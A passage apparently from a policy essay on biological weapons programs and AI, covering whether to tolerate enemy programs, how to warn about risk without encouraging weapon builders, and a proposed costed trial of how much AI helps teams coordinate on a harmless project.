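In Eden and colleagues, Montgomery objected that if the weapons are so difficult to build, perhaps governments should let their enemies waste effort on them rather than turn to something more efficient. He recalled that the United States let Iran buy lasers in the late 1970s, although it knew Iran was studying their use for enriching uranium, because American officials had concluded that the method would not work. He added that such a pursuit gives outsiders useful warning of a state's intentions.

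Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that tolerating banned weapons would amount to promoting them. She also argued that leaving an enemy's program alone requires certainty that it will fail, and biological weapons are difficult but possible to build, as the Soviet and American programs proved. American intelligence has a weak record of judging such programs. Leaving a program alone would also give its scientists the continuity and stability they need to learn. She says that others have tried this strategy and that it failed miserably, because what is unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another.

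Her reply is convincing about the danger of leaving a program alone. Outsiders also can't count on the warning Montgomery hopes for, since Western governments badly underestimated the Japanese and Soviet programs. But the memo supports his argument a little. It shows that public fears attracted al-Qaeda's interest, and al-Qaeda is not known to have produced a working biological weapon. Like Aum, it may have wasted resources that it could have used for something that worked. This consolation would disappear if AI made the work much easier.

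Dissuasion has the same weakness. A government can truthfully say that most programs have failed, but if the obstacles shrink, it will have to choose between giving an accurate warning and discouraging potential weapon builders. AI companies already face a version of this choice when they announce that a new model might help someone make a weapon. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable suggested publishing general findings, so that voters and legislators can judge the risk, and sharing sensitive details only with selected people. That would limit how much such an announcement helps someone make a weapon, but probably not the publicity it attracts.

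### What a test of organizational help would take

A test could show whether that choice is close if it separated AI's help to individuals from its help to the team as a whole. Researchers could assign teams to three conditions. In the first, teams would work without AI. In the second, each member would have a personal assistant with no access to colleagues' work. In the third, members would also share a system that had access to everyone's work, routed questions and suggested who should do what. The difference in results between the second and third conditions would measure what AI adds to coordination.

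The researchers could publish their results in full if the project were harmless and unlike weapons work. For example, a team might design, build, install and maintain a network of weather instruments, with no member knowing enough to do everything. Only counting finished projects would miss most of the information, so the researchers could also plant a fault at one stage and record how long the team took to trace it, or replace a member halfway through and measure how much the team's work suffered.

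Researchers could forbid contact between certain members, as secret programs do, to see whether a shared AI system makes up for the lost contact. But they could not ethically frighten people into hiding failures, so the test would miss one of the main causes of failure in Iraq and the Soviet Union.

The cost would be high but not extraordinary. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people over eight weeks, or about $12,400 per person. The table applies that rate to teams of five, with 75 teams in each group.

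| Design | People | Eight weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 750 | $9 million | $30 million |
| Three groups | 1,125 | $14 million | $45 million |

These figures are rough. Planning costs would not grow in proportion to the number of people, which would lower the total, but experienced staff would cost more than students, which would raise it. Even $45 million is small beside American spending on defenses against biological attack, which Spelling puts at tens of billions of dollars.

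Researchers would learn little from a cheap pilot. With 20 teams in each group, they would have a four in five chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.37 that AI added to one person's work at Procter & Gamble. To have the same chance of detecting a gain of 0.37, they would need about 115 teams in each group.

Time may be a bigger problem than money for a six-month team trial, because open models would probably catch up with the tested model before the trial ended. The results would come too late to help developers decide whether to release that model, but they could show which quick tests predict how much a model helps real teams. Developers could then use those tests before each release.
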